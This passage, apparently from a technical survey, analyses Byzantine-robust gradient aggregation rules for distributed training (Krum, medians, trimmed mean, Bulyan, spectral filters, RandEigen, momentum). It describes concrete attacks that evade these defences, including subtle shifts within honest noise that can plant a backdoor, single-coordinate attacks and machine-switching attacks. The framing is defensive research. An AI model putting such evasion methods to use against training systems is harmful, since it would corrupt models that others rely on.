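These figures probably understate the benefit of mixing. In the example with 101 workers, the average squared distance from the honest mean falls to 0.0002, whereas the proven upper bound is 0.08. Allouah and colleagues also measured the estimation error in each round of training an image classifier with 17 workers, two of them Byzantine. The error relative to the honest spread was consistently lower with mixing than with bucketing. They recommend mixing even before the trimmed mean because it raised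 accuracy in their experiments, although their theory shows no gain for that rule.

Like Krum, mixing compares every pair of vectors, so it takes time of order n²d and makes a coordinate-wise median much slower.

### The exact coefficient

To see how loose these upper bounds are, Bareilles and colleagues study the exact coefficient κ*, the smallest valid κ. For a rule A, it is

κ*(A) = sup ‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ_S‖² / V_S,

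where V_S is the variance of the vectors in S. The supremum, or least upper bound, covers all possible vectors and all sets S of n − f workers, except where the numerator and V_S are both zero. A single example provides a lower bound on κ*, while an upper bound needs a proof that covers every input.

For Krum, they reduce the constant in the upper bound from 6 to (1 + √2)², or about 5.83, by choosing a weight in the proof more carefully. Their lower bound comes from an almost even split. If n is even, n/2 − 1 workers send 1 and n/2 + 1 send 0, with f Byzantine workers among the zeros. Krum returns 0, and the ratio is

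(n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2).

With 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, no rule can do better than 3/14, or about 0.21. Krum's upper bound falls from 7.29 to 7.08, and the new lower bound is 1.125.

A small change to the example raises the lower bound further. Let ten workers send 0, seven send 1, and three send slightly more than 1. The zeros are now the tighter group, so Krum returns 0 even though only half the workers sent it. If three of the zeros are Byzantine, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 10/7, or about 1.43.

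The paper's main result is an upper bound for Multi-Krum, the rule that averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. (The printed theorem has the inequality sign the wrong way round, but the proof gives an upper bound.) For small m, it equals Krum's bound. When the Byzantine share is small, it starts to fall once m exceeds about 17 per cent of n, and it is lowest at m = n − f, where

κ* ≤ ((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))².

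For 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, this is 3.42, less than half of Krum's bound.

For the lower bound, suppose 3 workers send −1, 14 send 0, and 3 send slightly less than 1. Multi-Krum with m = 17 keeps the zeros and the positive numbers, because the positive numbers are slightly closer to 0 than the negative ones are. If the workers sending positive numbers are Byzantine, the rule has discarded three honest workers and kept three Byzantine ones. Its output is about 3/17, while the honest mean is −3/17. The ratio of squared error to the honest workers' variance is about 0.86, four times the floor. In general, this construction gives a ratio of 4f/(n − 2f) whenever n is greater than 3f.

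The gap between these bounds widens as the Byzantine share f/n shrinks. When f/n approaches zero, the upper bound approaches 1 and the lower bound approaches 0, so the bounds don't show whether Multi-Krum behaves like the trimmed mean or like Krum.

The cancellation argument from the trimmed mean closes most of this gap. With m = n − f, Multi-Krum keeps as many vectors as there are honest ones, so it wrongly keeps at most f vectors and wrongly discards equally many. Measured from the honest mean, the honest vectors sum to zero, and every honest vector that the rule keeps cancels. Only 2f vectors remain. Bareilles and colleagues' own lemmas limit how far away the wrongly kept vectors can be, and combining the two steps gives

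κ* ≤ (2f/(n − f)) · (1 + (√(2(n − f)) + √f)²/(n − 2f)).

For small f/n, this is about 6f/n, and the lower bound is about 4f/n. Multi-Krum with m = n − f therefore has the same dependence on the Byzantine share as the trimmed mean, without bucketing or mixing.

The next table lists the best of these bounds for 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine. The medians' lower bound comes from the almost even split, and the trimmed mean's lower bound is the floor.

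| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.43 | 7.08 |
| Coordinate-wise and geometric median | 1.13 | 5.90 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 17 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.21 | 1.56 |

The ranges overlap too much to rank all the rules. Bareilles and colleagues list finding the exact coefficients of the medians and the trimmed mean as an open problem.

### When honest workers draw from the same data

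The worst cases above involve unusual honest vectors, such as two distant clusters of equal size. These are unlikely if all honest workers draw from the same distribution and each averages over many examples, because the averages then follow a bell curve, with most of them near the centre. Yin and colleagues show how much this improves accuracy.

Suppose each of n workers holds q examples, and a fraction ε of the workers is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at no less than some minimum rate in every direction, Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the parameters with an error below the order of

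ε/√q + 1/√(nq).

One worker's average has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√q. The first term is this deviation multiplied by the Byzantine share ε, and the second is the usual sampling error for all nq examples. The formula omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. The two terms are equal when ε = 1/√n, so with 100 workers, up to about ten Byzantine ones add no more to this bound than sampling error does, constants aside.

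Gradient descent with the trimmed mean achieves this rate. With the coordinate-wise median, the error has a third term, 1/q, which comes from the median's bias. Averaging a worker's q examples reduces both the spread and the skewness by a factor of √q, and the bias depends on their product. The third term adds little if each worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers. With 100 workers and 10,000 examples each, it is 0.0001, while the sampling error is 0.001. With 10,000 workers and 100 examples each, the sampling error is the same, but the third term is 0.01, ten times larger, even if every worker is honest.

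Yin and colleagues also give a median-based algorithm that needs only one round of communication. For strongly convex quadratic losses, it has the same rate as gradient descent with the median.

Standard proofs for the median of means would have shown only that the server's result is about as accurate as one honest worker's, which is also what a constant κ implies. Yin and colleagues obtain the better rate by using the fact that the workers' averages are nearly Gaussian. An earlier analysis of the geometric median of group means gave a first term of √ε/√q. If 1% of the workers are Byzantine, √ε is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, so this term is ten times smaller in the new rate.

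The improvement depends on the shape of the gradient distribution. *Distributed* guarantees of this kind require each coordinate of the gradient to have limited skewness or light tails, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) attributes the factor ε to these strong assumptions. If only the covariance of the gradients is bounded, the best possible error is of order √ε, which matches a squared error of order f/n. The errors of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean are then larger than this by a factor of √d, because the covariance bound limits the variance in each direction, and the total over all d directions can be d times that limit.

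## What does the number of parameters change?

The factor of √d is consistent with the upper bounds on κ, none of which depends on d, because the two results use different measures of the honest workers' disagreement. The definition of κ uses the honest variance V, which is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates, while robust statistics usually uses the largest variance in any single direction. A bound in terms of V can therefore grow with the number of parameters even though κ does not.

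### Total variance and directional variance

The variance of the honest vectors in the direction of a unit vector v is the variance of their inner products with v. V_max is the largest such variance over all directions.

V_max is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, the d × d table that holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The corresponding eigenvector is the direction in which the vectors vary most, and V_max is the variance in that direction. The honest variance V is the sum of all d eigenvalues, so it lies between V_max and d · V_max.

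A rule whose κ is of order ε has an error of order √(εV). The best guarantee in robust statistics, when the only assumption is a bound on the directional variance, is an error of order √(εV_max). Suppose a model has a million parameters, a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, and the coordinates of the honest vectors are independent with variance 1. With enough workers, V is about a million and V_max is about 1, so √(εV) is about 316 and √(εV_max) is about 0.32. For comparison, a typical honest vector is about 1,000 away from the honest mean.

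The lower bound on κ does not rule out the smaller error, because its proof uses a model with one parameter, where V and V_max are equal. The proof shows that some inputs force an error of order √(εV), but all the variance in those inputs lies in one direction.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, trace the √d in earlier work on distributed training to this difference. They point out that the bound Yin and colleagues placed on the total variance of the gradients usually grows with d. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, sort rules by the same criterion. They call a rule weak if its worst-case error can be of order √d times √V_max, and strong if that error is at most a constant times √V_max, up to logarithmic factors. The medians and the trimmed mean are weak.

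### How small shifts add up

The coordinate-wise median is accurate for each parameter, but its errors accumulate across parameters. Suppose the honest values for every parameter follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a tenth of the workers send a huge positive number for every parameter. The median of all the values is then the point with 5/9 of the honest values below it, which is about 0.14. This error is harmless in one coordinate, but with a million parameters, the output is 0.14 · √1,000,000 = 140 away from the honest mean.

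The geometric median treats each gradient as one point but has the same problem. Diakonikolas and Kane state that its error on Gaussian data is at least of order ε√d if the adversary places all its points in the same direction. This follows from the balance of forces, in which every input pulls the median towards itself with the same strength.

Suppose that the Byzantine vectors are very far away in direction u and have moved the median a distance δ from the honest mean. Their combined pull along u is proportional to ε. In high dimensions, nearly all honest vectors are about √d from their mean and almost perpendicular to u. Each of them therefore pulls the median back along u with a strength of only δ/√(d + δ²). The forces balance when

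(1 − ε) · δ/√(d + δ²) = ε, which gives δ = ε√d/√(1 − 2ε).

For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, δ is about 112. Most of each honest worker's pull is perpendicular to u and cancels against the pulls of the other honest workers, while the Byzantine workers all pull in the same direction.

The errors can be larger if the honest vectors are not Gaussian. According to Zhu and colleagues, if the honest vectors have variance at most 1 in every direction, both medians and the trimmed mean have a worst-case error of at least order √(εd). The trimmed mean reaches this order in the following example. For each parameter independently, a ninth of the honest workers send 3.18 and the rest send 0, so the honest values have mean 0.354 and variance 1. A tenth of all workers are Byzantine and send only zeros.

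The trimmed mean discards the largest tenth of the values for each parameter, which removes every value of 3.18, and returns 0. The total error is 0.354 · 1,000 = 354. The plain average would be only 35 away from the honest mean, but a different attack could move it anywhere.

The next table compares the orders of magnitude for a million parameters and ε = 0.1. It leaves out constants and assumes there are enough workers.

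| Honest vectors | Medians | Best efficient methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√d = 100 | ε√log(1/ε) ≈ 0.15 |
| Any shape, variance at most 1 in every direction | at least √(εd) ≈ 316 | √ε ≈ 0.32 |

### One large error, and Bulyan

An attacker can also put the whole error into a single parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) observe in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that a distance can't show whether two vectors disagree slightly on every coordinate, as honest gradients do, or greatly on one. In the example with a million parameters, two honest vectors are about 1,414 apart. If a Byzantine worker takes the honest mean and adds 900 to one coordinate, its vector is only about 1,345 from a typical honest vector. Krum scores vectors by their distances, so it ranks this vector above the honest ones, even though honest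 values for the altered parameter differ by only about 1.

The largest addition an attacker can make without being detected grows with √d. Against Krum, it also grows with √f, because f identical Byzantine vectors are at distance zero from one another and so lower one another's scores. The attacker does not need to see the honest gradients, since it can compute its own gradient and make the addition to that.

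This attack is consistent with the proof that training with Krum converges. The loss of a neural network has many regions where the gradient is small, and the paper argues that the attacker can steer the model towards a bad one. In one experiment, 30 honest workers and 27 Byzantine ones trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits. The attack stopped after the first 50 rounds, but the model trained with Krum was still ineffective 950 rounds later.

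El Mhamdi and colleagues' defence is Bulyan, which combines an existing rule such as Krum with a median for each parameter:

1. The server applies the existing rule to the received vectors, moves the vector it picks to a separate list, and repeats this with the remaining vectors until the list holds n − 2f of them.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the n − 2f listed values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

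Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the workers may be Byzantine. When it uses Krum as the existing rule, it takes time of order n²d, the same as Krum alone, because the server computes each distance only once. The last two selections in the first step have only 2f + 2 and 2f + 1 vectors to choose from, although Krum requires at least 2f + 3 and the paper states that every selection has that many. This does not affect the limit on each parameter's error.

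That limit comes from the second step. For each parameter, the server leaves out 2f of the listed values. The list contains at most f Byzantine vectors, so at least f of the values left out are honest. A Byzantine value that enters the average is therefore no further from the median than some honest value, and the server would leave out a value with 900 added to it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that if the gradient noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, each coordinate of Bulyan's output is, on average, within order √(V/d) of any honest worker's value. In the example this is about 1. But an error of 1 in each of a million coordinates gives a Euclidean distance of 1,000, which is as far from the honest mean as a typical honest vector. Bulyan's guarantee therefore rules out one large error but not many small ones, and the rule remains a weak aggregator.

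In the experiments, Bulyan did as well as averaging only the honest gradients when 9 of 39 workers were Byzantine, on both handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Krum failed on the digits at the same learning rate. At a fifth of that rate, Krum withstood the attack, but the model learned more slowly.

### The spectral filter

A strong aggregator has to be accurate in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. Tukey's median, from the 1970s, is a point chosen to be close to the one-dimensional median in every direction at once. Its error on Gaussian data is of order ε, but computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for all inputs in high dimensions.

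*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes a polynomial-time filter that avoids the factor of √d. The paper first appeared in 2016, the same year as a related method by Lai, Rao and Vempala.

The filter is designed to detect Byzantine vectors that together move the average far, since finding every Byzantine vector may be impossible. In the example with a million parameters, all honest vectors lie about 1,000 from their mean, so a Byzantine vector at that distance doesn't stand out. Byzantine vectors that point in random directions largely cancel one another and do little harm. To move the average far, they have to point in roughly the same direction, which makes them detectable as a group.

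If a fraction ε of the vectors moves the average by δ in direction v, those vectors must lie, on average, about δ/ε from the honest mean along v. They therefore add at least about ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. With ε = 0.1 and a shift of 100, they add about 100,000, whereas the honest vectors alone have a variance of 1. The server can find this direction without knowing who is Byzantine by looking for the direction with the greatest variance.

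The filter repeats four steps:

1. The server computes the average and the covariance matrix of the vectors it still has.
2. It finds the top eigenvalue and the top eigenvector.
3. If the top eigenvalue is not much larger than honest vectors would produce, it returns the average and stops.
4. Otherwise it measures how far each vector lies from the average along the top eigenvector, removes vectors that lie far out or gives them less weight, and starts again.

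In the running example, one of the five workers is Byzantine and sends (−6, 4). The covariance matrix of the five vectors has a top eigenvalue of 10.3, with an eigenvector of about (0.87, −0.49). Along this direction, the Byzantine vector is 6.4 from the average, and the honest vectors are between 1.4 and 1.8 away. If the server removes the furthest vector, the top eigenvalue for the remaining four falls to 0.022. The server then returns their average, which is the honest mean.

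With many workers, honest and Byzantine vectors overlap along the top eigenvector, so the server can't avoid removing some honest ones. It only has to remove more Byzantine vectors than honest ones. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomised version that considers only the fraction ε of vectors furthest from the average along the eigenvector, and removes each with probability proportional to its squared distance from that average. Honest vectors contribute a limited amount to the variance, so when the total variance is far too high, most of the squared distance comes from Byzantine vectors. On average, each round therefore removes at least as many Byzantine vectors as honest ones.

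Each round removes at least the vector furthest out, so the process ends after at most n rounds. With probability at least two thirds, it removes at most a small multiple of εn honest vectors in total. A version that reduces the vectors' weights instead of removing them avoids this chance of failure but may need more rounds.

Lai, Rao and Vempala's method repeatedly halves the set of directions still to be estimated, instead of searching for the bad direction. As Diakonikolas and Kane summarise it, the server first removes the most extreme vectors, which brings the total variance close to its normal value. At least half of the eigenvalues must then be close to normal too, and the plain average is already accurate in the corresponding directions. The server keeps the average in those directions, restricts the vectors to the other half, and repeats. With a million parameters, about 20 halvings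 are enough. The error on Gaussian data is larger than the filter's by a factor of √log d, which is about 3.7 for a million parameters.

### Why a small top eigenvalue guarantees a small error

The filter can stop at step 3 because of how dropping vectors affects their average. Take any set of vectors whose covariance has top eigenvalue Λ, and drop a fraction p of them. Let a be the average of the remaining vectors and b the average of those dropped. The average of the whole set is (1 − p)a + pb, so dropping the vectors moves the average by p‖b − a‖.

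The distance between the two groups also creates variance. Along the line from a to b, it contributes p(1 − p)‖b − a‖², and the variance in that direction can't exceed Λ. The squared shift in the average is therefore at most

pΛ/(1 − p).

The inequality holds for every group of vectors of the same size, so it holds for the Byzantine vectors even though the server doesn't know which ones they are. If a tenth of the remaining vectors are Byzantine and the top eigenvalue is 2, the average of all the remaining vectors lies within √(0.1 · 2/0.9) ≈ 0.47 of the average of the remaining honest ones.

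The filter has also removed some honest vectors, which may have shifted the average of those that remain. The same inequality bounds this shift when applied to the full set of honest vectors, with V_max in place of Λ. If the filter has removed only a small multiple of εn honest vectors and Λ is at most a small multiple of V_max, both shifts are of order √(εV_max), with no factor that depends on the number of parameters.

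Diakonikolas and Kane prove a sharper version for honest vectors with a known variance of 1 in every direction. The filter's error bound then depends only on how far the top eigenvalue exceeds 1, not on the whole eigenvalue. This reduces the error on Gaussian data to order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.15 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

Step 3 requires a threshold, so the server needs to know roughly how large V_max is. If the threshold is a fixed number, the filter has no finite κ, because it tolerates some Byzantine influence even when all honest vectors are identical. An exhaustive search would remove the need for a threshold. The server could examine every group of n − f vectors and average the group with the smallest top eigenvalue. The honest workers form one of the groups, so the winning eigenvalue is at most V_max. The winning group and the honest group share at least n − 2f vectors, and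 applying the inequality to each group shows that the squared error is at most

4 · f/(n − 2f) · V_max.

This is only four times the lower bound for any rule, with V_max in place of V. Like minimum-diameter averaging, the search takes exponential time, so it is practical only with few workers.

### Strong aggregators in training

Data and Diggavi applied high-dimensional robust estimation to SGD in 2021, in a setting where the workers hold different data and take several steps between messages. A year later, Zhu and colleagues compared several estimators as aggregation rules, including the filter. With n workers that hold q examples each, and gradients whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, their best versions learn the parameters of a strongly convex model with a squared error of order

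ε/q + d/(nq),

up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound that they prove for all methods. For the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, the corresponding upper bound is d times as large.

The original filter requires a lot of computation because the covariance matrix of a million parameters has a trillion entries. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues therefore split the model into intervals of 1,000 parameters and filtered each interval separately. Lee and colleagues found that one training step took about 35 seconds with intervals of 1,000 parameters and 263 seconds with intervals of 5,000.

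Splitting the vectors brings back part of the dependence on d. If the server filters K pieces separately, each piece may have an error of order √(εV_max). The squared errors add, so the total error may be √K times as large. With a million parameters in pieces of 1,000, that is a factor of about 32. An attacker can spread a shift evenly over the pieces so that it stays below the threshold in each one. Lee and colleagues report that the HiDRA attack, which two of them published with another researcher in 2023, demonstrated that these practical versions lose the original filter's guarantee.

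Lee and colleagues' own rule, RandEigen, filters all parameters together but works on much shorter vectors. Its main steps are as follows:

1. The server multiplies every received vector by the same random matrix, which shortens it from d numbers to about 100 · log d. With high probability, this changes the distances between vectors by no more than about ten per cent.
2. It runs the randomised filter on the short vectors, and approximates the top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random starting vector by the covariance matrix.
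3. It stops when the top eigenvalue hardly changes from one round to the next, or when it has reached a limit on the number of rounds or removals.
4. It averages the original, full-length vectors of the workers that are left.

The stopping condition replaces the threshold, so the server does not need to know V_max in advance. The running time is of order nd, up to logarithmic factors. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the older filter on 1,000 parameters at once, and more than 300 times as fast on about 9,000. With 100 workers and an image classifier of about 260,000 parameters, RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per training step, while the filter took about 38 seconds when run on pieces of 1,000 parameters. The plain average took less than a hundredth of a second.

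The paper also reports running times for a language model with 512 times as many parameters and a fifth as many workers. RandEigen took 1.6 seconds per step, and the older filter again took about 38 seconds. If running time grew in proportion to nd, both would have taken about 100 times as long as on the image classifier. These figures therefore do not confirm the predicted scaling for large models.

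Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first strong aggregator with a running time of this order. Zhu and colleagues had already written in 2022 that two methods from 2019 could reduce the filter's running time to order nd without making it less accurate. RandEigen's clearer advantage is that it works without a threshold.

The theorem gives a weak guarantee for a strong aggregator. It requires that at most one worker in twelve is Byzantine, and bounds the expected error by √20 · (2/ε + 2) · √V_max. The factor multiplying √V_max is about 116 when ε is 1/12 and about 900 when ε is 0.01. The bound gets worse as ε, the fraction of Byzantine workers, falls, whereas the error of a good filter shrinks like √ε.

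### When there are fewer workers than parameters

All of these comparisons assumed that V_max could be as small as V/d. With few workers this is impossible. Let h = n − f be the number of honest workers. Their h deviations from the honest mean add up to zero, so each deviation is determined by the other h − 1. The deviations therefore span at most h − 1 perpendicular directions, and the honest vectors have no variance in any other direction. At most h − 1 eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are positive, and these add up to V. The largest eigenvalue can't be smaller than their average, so

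V_max ≥ V/(h − 1).

The ratio of √(εV) to √(εV_max) is therefore at most √(h − 1), regardless of the number of parameters. With 90 honest workers, a strong guarantee can be at most about 9.4 times as tight as a weak one of the same form, compared with 1,000 times in the example with a million parameters.

If 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the honest coordinates are independent with variance 1, V is still about a million, but V_max is now at least 11,000. (With Gaussian coordinates it is only slightly higher, since 90 random vectors in a million dimensions are nearly perpendicular.) The strong guarantee √(εV_max) rises from 0.32 to about 33. A threshold below 11,000 would make the filter remove honest vectors. The ten Byzantine workers can therefore all send vectors about 350 from the honest mean in the same direction, which shifts the average by 35 without raising the variance in that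 direction above the threshold.

An error of 33 may still be small enough, because even without an attack, the average of 90 honest vectors is about 105 from the mean of their distribution. A strong aggregator can therefore keep the damage from Byzantine workers below this sampling error. The guarantee of 316 is too weak to ensure this, though the medians' actual errors may be much smaller than their worst case.

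The sample sizes in the theorems reflect the same limit. Diakonikolas and Kane's results require at least on the order of d/ε vectors when the only assumption is that the variance in each direction is bounded. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that means about 10 million workers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Achieving the smaller error possible on Gaussian-like data takes ten times as many. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the sampling term d/n falls to the size of the Byzantine term ε only when n reaches d/ε. With 100 workers and the same d and ε, the sampling term is 100,000 times as large as the Byzantine term.

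For n Gaussian vectors in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, the top eigenvalue of their sample covariance is close to (1 + √(d/n))². With a million parameters, this is about 10,000 for 100 workers, 1.7 for 10 million workers and 1.2 for 100 million workers. The top eigenvalue comes close to the true variance of 1 only with millions of workers.

The experiments with strong aggregators are far from these numbers. Zhu and colleagues tested the filter with 100 workers, and Lee and colleagues used 100 workers for a model with about 260,000 parameters and 20 workers for a language model with about 134 million. Even if all 20 workers are honest, the ratio between the two kinds of guarantee is at most √19, or about 4.4.

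The limit on V_max also affects the comparison between RandEigen and the trimmed mean. When one worker in twelve is Byzantine, RandEigen's theorem bounds the squared error by 13,520 · V_max, which is at least 13,520 · V/(h − 1). The trimmed mean's bound is 0.66 · V. RandEigen's bound can therefore be tighter only with more than about 20,000 honest workers, whatever the number of parameters. When one worker in 100 is Byzantine, the threshold is about 13 million honest workers. RandEigen may do much better in practice than its theorem guarantees, but the theorem is not a reason to prefer it with only a few dozen workers.

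However, the original filter needs less computation when there are few workers. The server doesn't have to build the covariance matrix, because the n-by-n table of inner products between the received vectors has the same non-zero eigenvalues once the average is subtracted from each vector. The table also contains the distances that the filter needs in step 4, and the server can update it after each removal without going back to the full vectors. Computing the table takes time of order n²d, the same as Krum, and the server doesn't have to cut the model into pieces. With 100 workers and 260,000 parameters, RandEigen shortens each vector to about 1,250 numbers, which takes roughly 12 times as many multiplications as computing the table. Shortening the vectors saves work only with more than about 1,000 workers.

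Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested how well strong estimators work with fewer vectors than dimensions. In the standard implementation of the filter, the eigenvalue threshold for data with variance 1 depends only on the expected share of corrupted vectors. If that share is a tenth, the threshold is about 1.7. But with 90 honest vectors in a million dimensions, the top eigenvalue of the honest vectors' covariance is above 11,000, so the filter would keep removing honest vectors. They added a term of √(d/n) to the threshold, which becomes negligible when there are many more vectors (n) than dimensions (d).

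With this and another small change to the removal step, several estimators came close to the average of the uncorrupted vectors, even with very little data. The best was usually a 2019 method that scores each vector on all high-variance directions together instead of only the top one. These results agree with the calculation for 100 workers, in which a strong aggregator kept the Byzantine error below the sampling error.

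These results hold for honest data that are close to Gaussian and have a known covariance. Anderson and Phillips found that the improvement became less reliable when the data were far from Gaussian. A server that trains a neural network usually doesn't know the covariance of the honest gradients, and that covariance changes as the model learns. A strong aggregator also gains little if the honest vectors differ mainly in one direction, for instance because the workers form two groups with different data. V_max is then almost as large as V, so a bound in terms of V_max is hardly tighter than one in terms of V, even with a million parameters and any number of workers.

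## What happens when honest gradients disagree?

If all honest workers send the same vector, a rule with a finite κ returns exactly that vector. When they don't, its squared error can be as large as κ times the honest variance V. Honest workers disagree because each computes its gradient on a random batch and they may hold different data.

Ruan and colleagues separate the two causes. The honest mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the honest vectors, so V can't exceed their average squared distance to the honest gradient ∇h(θ). Each honest vector differs from ∇h(θ) by its gradient noise plus the gap between that worker's true gradient and ∇h(θ). The noise is zero on average, so the cross terms vanish in expectation, and

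E[V] ≤ σ² + G².

The expected squared error of an (f, κ)-robust rule is therefore at most κσ² + κG². Averaging each worker's gradients over many rounds can remove only the first term.

### A small bias in every round

To stay hidden, an attacker can send vectors that lie within the honest noise but push in the same direction every round. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, introduced such an attack. By making limited changes to many parameters, the attacker can disrupt training or plant a backdoor (a hidden response to inputs of the attacker's choice). The attack got past all the defences that existed at the time. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) attributes this to the defences keeping no history, since the attack is statistically indistinguishable from honest behaviour in any single round.

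In the version Ruan and colleagues use for their tests, the Byzantine workers compute the mean and standard deviation of the honest vectors. They then send the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, choosing the multiple between −2 and 2 that moves the server's output furthest.

An attacker can shift the coordinate-wise median without sending extreme values. Suppose that 90 of 100 workers are honest and that their values for one parameter follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 around the true gradient. The ten Byzantine workers send values about half a standard deviation above the true gradient. These values look ordinary, since about 62 per cent of honest values lie at least that far from it. They still shift the median by about 0.14, as much as the huge values in the earlier example did, because the median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it.

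In one round, the median's random error is about 0.13, so the shift of 0.14 is hard to distinguish from the random error. Averaged over 10,000 rounds, the random error falls to about 0.0013, but the shift is still 0.14. If the honest loss is ½θ², training settles near θ = −0.14 instead of the minimum at 0.

The plain average would shift by only 0.05 in this example. Fedin and Gorbunov likewise point out that training with robust rules can do worse than plain averaging under particular attacks.

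### Why the server needs a memory

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proved this weakness for permutation-invariant methods, meaning those for which shuffling the workers' names separately in every round does not change the result. A server that uses only the current round's vectors is in this class, because the names then carry no information. For every such method, there is a strongly convex problem on which some error remains however long it trains. Ruan and colleagues give this error as order (f/n)σ².

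Two cases show where the error comes from. Both have 1,000 workers, at most 100 of them Byzantine, and one parameter θ.

- In case A, nobody is Byzantine. Each worker's gradient is θ with probability 95 per cent and θ − 4.59σ with probability 5 per cent. This noise has variance σ², and the gradient is θ − 0.229σ on average, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0.229σ.
- In case B, 900 honest workers always send θ, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0. The 100 Byzantine workers imitate the noise of case A. In each round they draw a random number K with the same distribution as the number of low values in case A. Then K of them send θ − 4.59σ and the others send θ.

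The imitation can fail only if case A produces more than 100 low values in a round, which happens less than once in a billion rounds. Otherwise, the server receives the same data in both cases except for the names, so a method that ignores the names ends up at the same θ in both. In at least one case, the honest gradient at that θ has length at least 0.115σ, so its squared length is at least about 0.013σ², or roughly an eighth of (f/n)σ².

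A server that records which worker sent each value can easily distinguish case A from case B. After 100 rounds, a typical worker in case A has sent about five low values, while 900 workers in case B have sent none.

This requires the Byzantine workers to stay the same from round to round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* shows that if a different group can be Byzantine each round, the limit applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Rules such as Krum and the median need only a bound on the number of Byzantine workers in each round, so in theory they tolerate an attacker that switches machines. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* acknowledges that this guarantee is stronger in one respect, but argues that it is worth giving up to defend against attacks hidden in the noise. Its algorithm uses each worker's history, and a Byzantine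 worker that stays within the algorithm's thresholds has a negligible influence on convergence.

### How momentum shrinks the noise

The simplest form of memory is worker momentum. Each honest worker i keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that average to the server in place of its latest gradient:

mᵢ,ₜ = β · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gᵢ,ₜ.

β lies between 0 and 1, and a larger β gives more weight to past gradients. The server applies its usual aggregation rule to the vectors mᵢ,ₜ, though Byzantine workers may still send anything.

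Let Vₜ now stand for the variance of the honest running averages in round t. The proof by Ruan and colleagues rests on a recursion for this variance. When honest data differ by at most G², it reads

E[Vₜ] ≤ β · E[Vₜ₋₁] + (1 − β)²σ² + (1 − β)G².

The new noise enters with weight 1 − β and is independent of everything before it, so its variance is multiplied by (1 − β)². The differences between datasets point the same way in every round, so no cancellation occurs and they enter with the full factor 1 − β. After many rounds the bound settles at

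(1 − β)σ² + G².

With β = 0.9, the noise term is a tenth of its original size. If the parameters hardly move, the variance of the noise in a running average is exactly σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is σ²/19 for β = 0.9 and σ²/199 for β = 0.99.

In the example with the median, β = 0.99 reduces the honest standard deviation from 1 to about 0.07. The ten Byzantine workers can then shift the median by at most about 0.01 instead of 0.14.

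However, a running average includes outdated gradients, computed in earlier rounds at different parameters. Ruan and colleagues tie the length of the average's memory to the step size γ by setting β = 1 − 36γL, where L is the smoothness constant. The average then reaches back about 1/(36γL) rounds. In that time the parameters move by roughly ‖∇h(θ)‖/(36L), so the gradient changes by only about 1/36 of its length. Smaller steps allow a longer memory. If γ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over a run of T rounds, the remaining noise term shrinks at the same rate and leaves no error floor.

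Momentum is vulnerable to an attacker who switches between machines. When a Byzantine worker becomes honest again, its running average still includes the false gradients. With β = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the resulting error remains after ten honest rounds. By rotating through the machines, the attacker can contaminate every worker's average while controlling only one machine at a time.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) tested this with three workers over 3,000 rounds, using the plain average and the coordinate-wise median. The Byzantine worker's identity changed in 45, 90 or 999 of the rounds. With each momentum setting, the error levelled off above the optimum, and the parameters ended up further from the optimum under stronger attacks.

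### Variance reduction and larger batches

Honest workers can also send less noisy gradients in the first place. Variance reduction, a family of techniques from ordinary optimisation, does this without computing the full gradient in every round. In Fedin and Gorbunov's method, each worker keeps an older set of parameters w at which it has computed the gradient on all its data. At the current parameters θ, it picks a random example j and computes

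∇ℓⱼ(θ) − ∇ℓⱼ(w) + ∇h(w),

where ℓⱼ is the loss on that example. (In practice it averages over a batch of b examples.) The first two terms use the same example, so most of its peculiarities cancel when θ is close to w. With a batch of b examples, the variance of the noise is at most L²‖θ − w‖²/b. In each round, the worker replaces w with the current parameters with a small probability. As training settles, θ and w approach the same point and the noise disappears, which leaves a Byzantine vector nowhere to hide.

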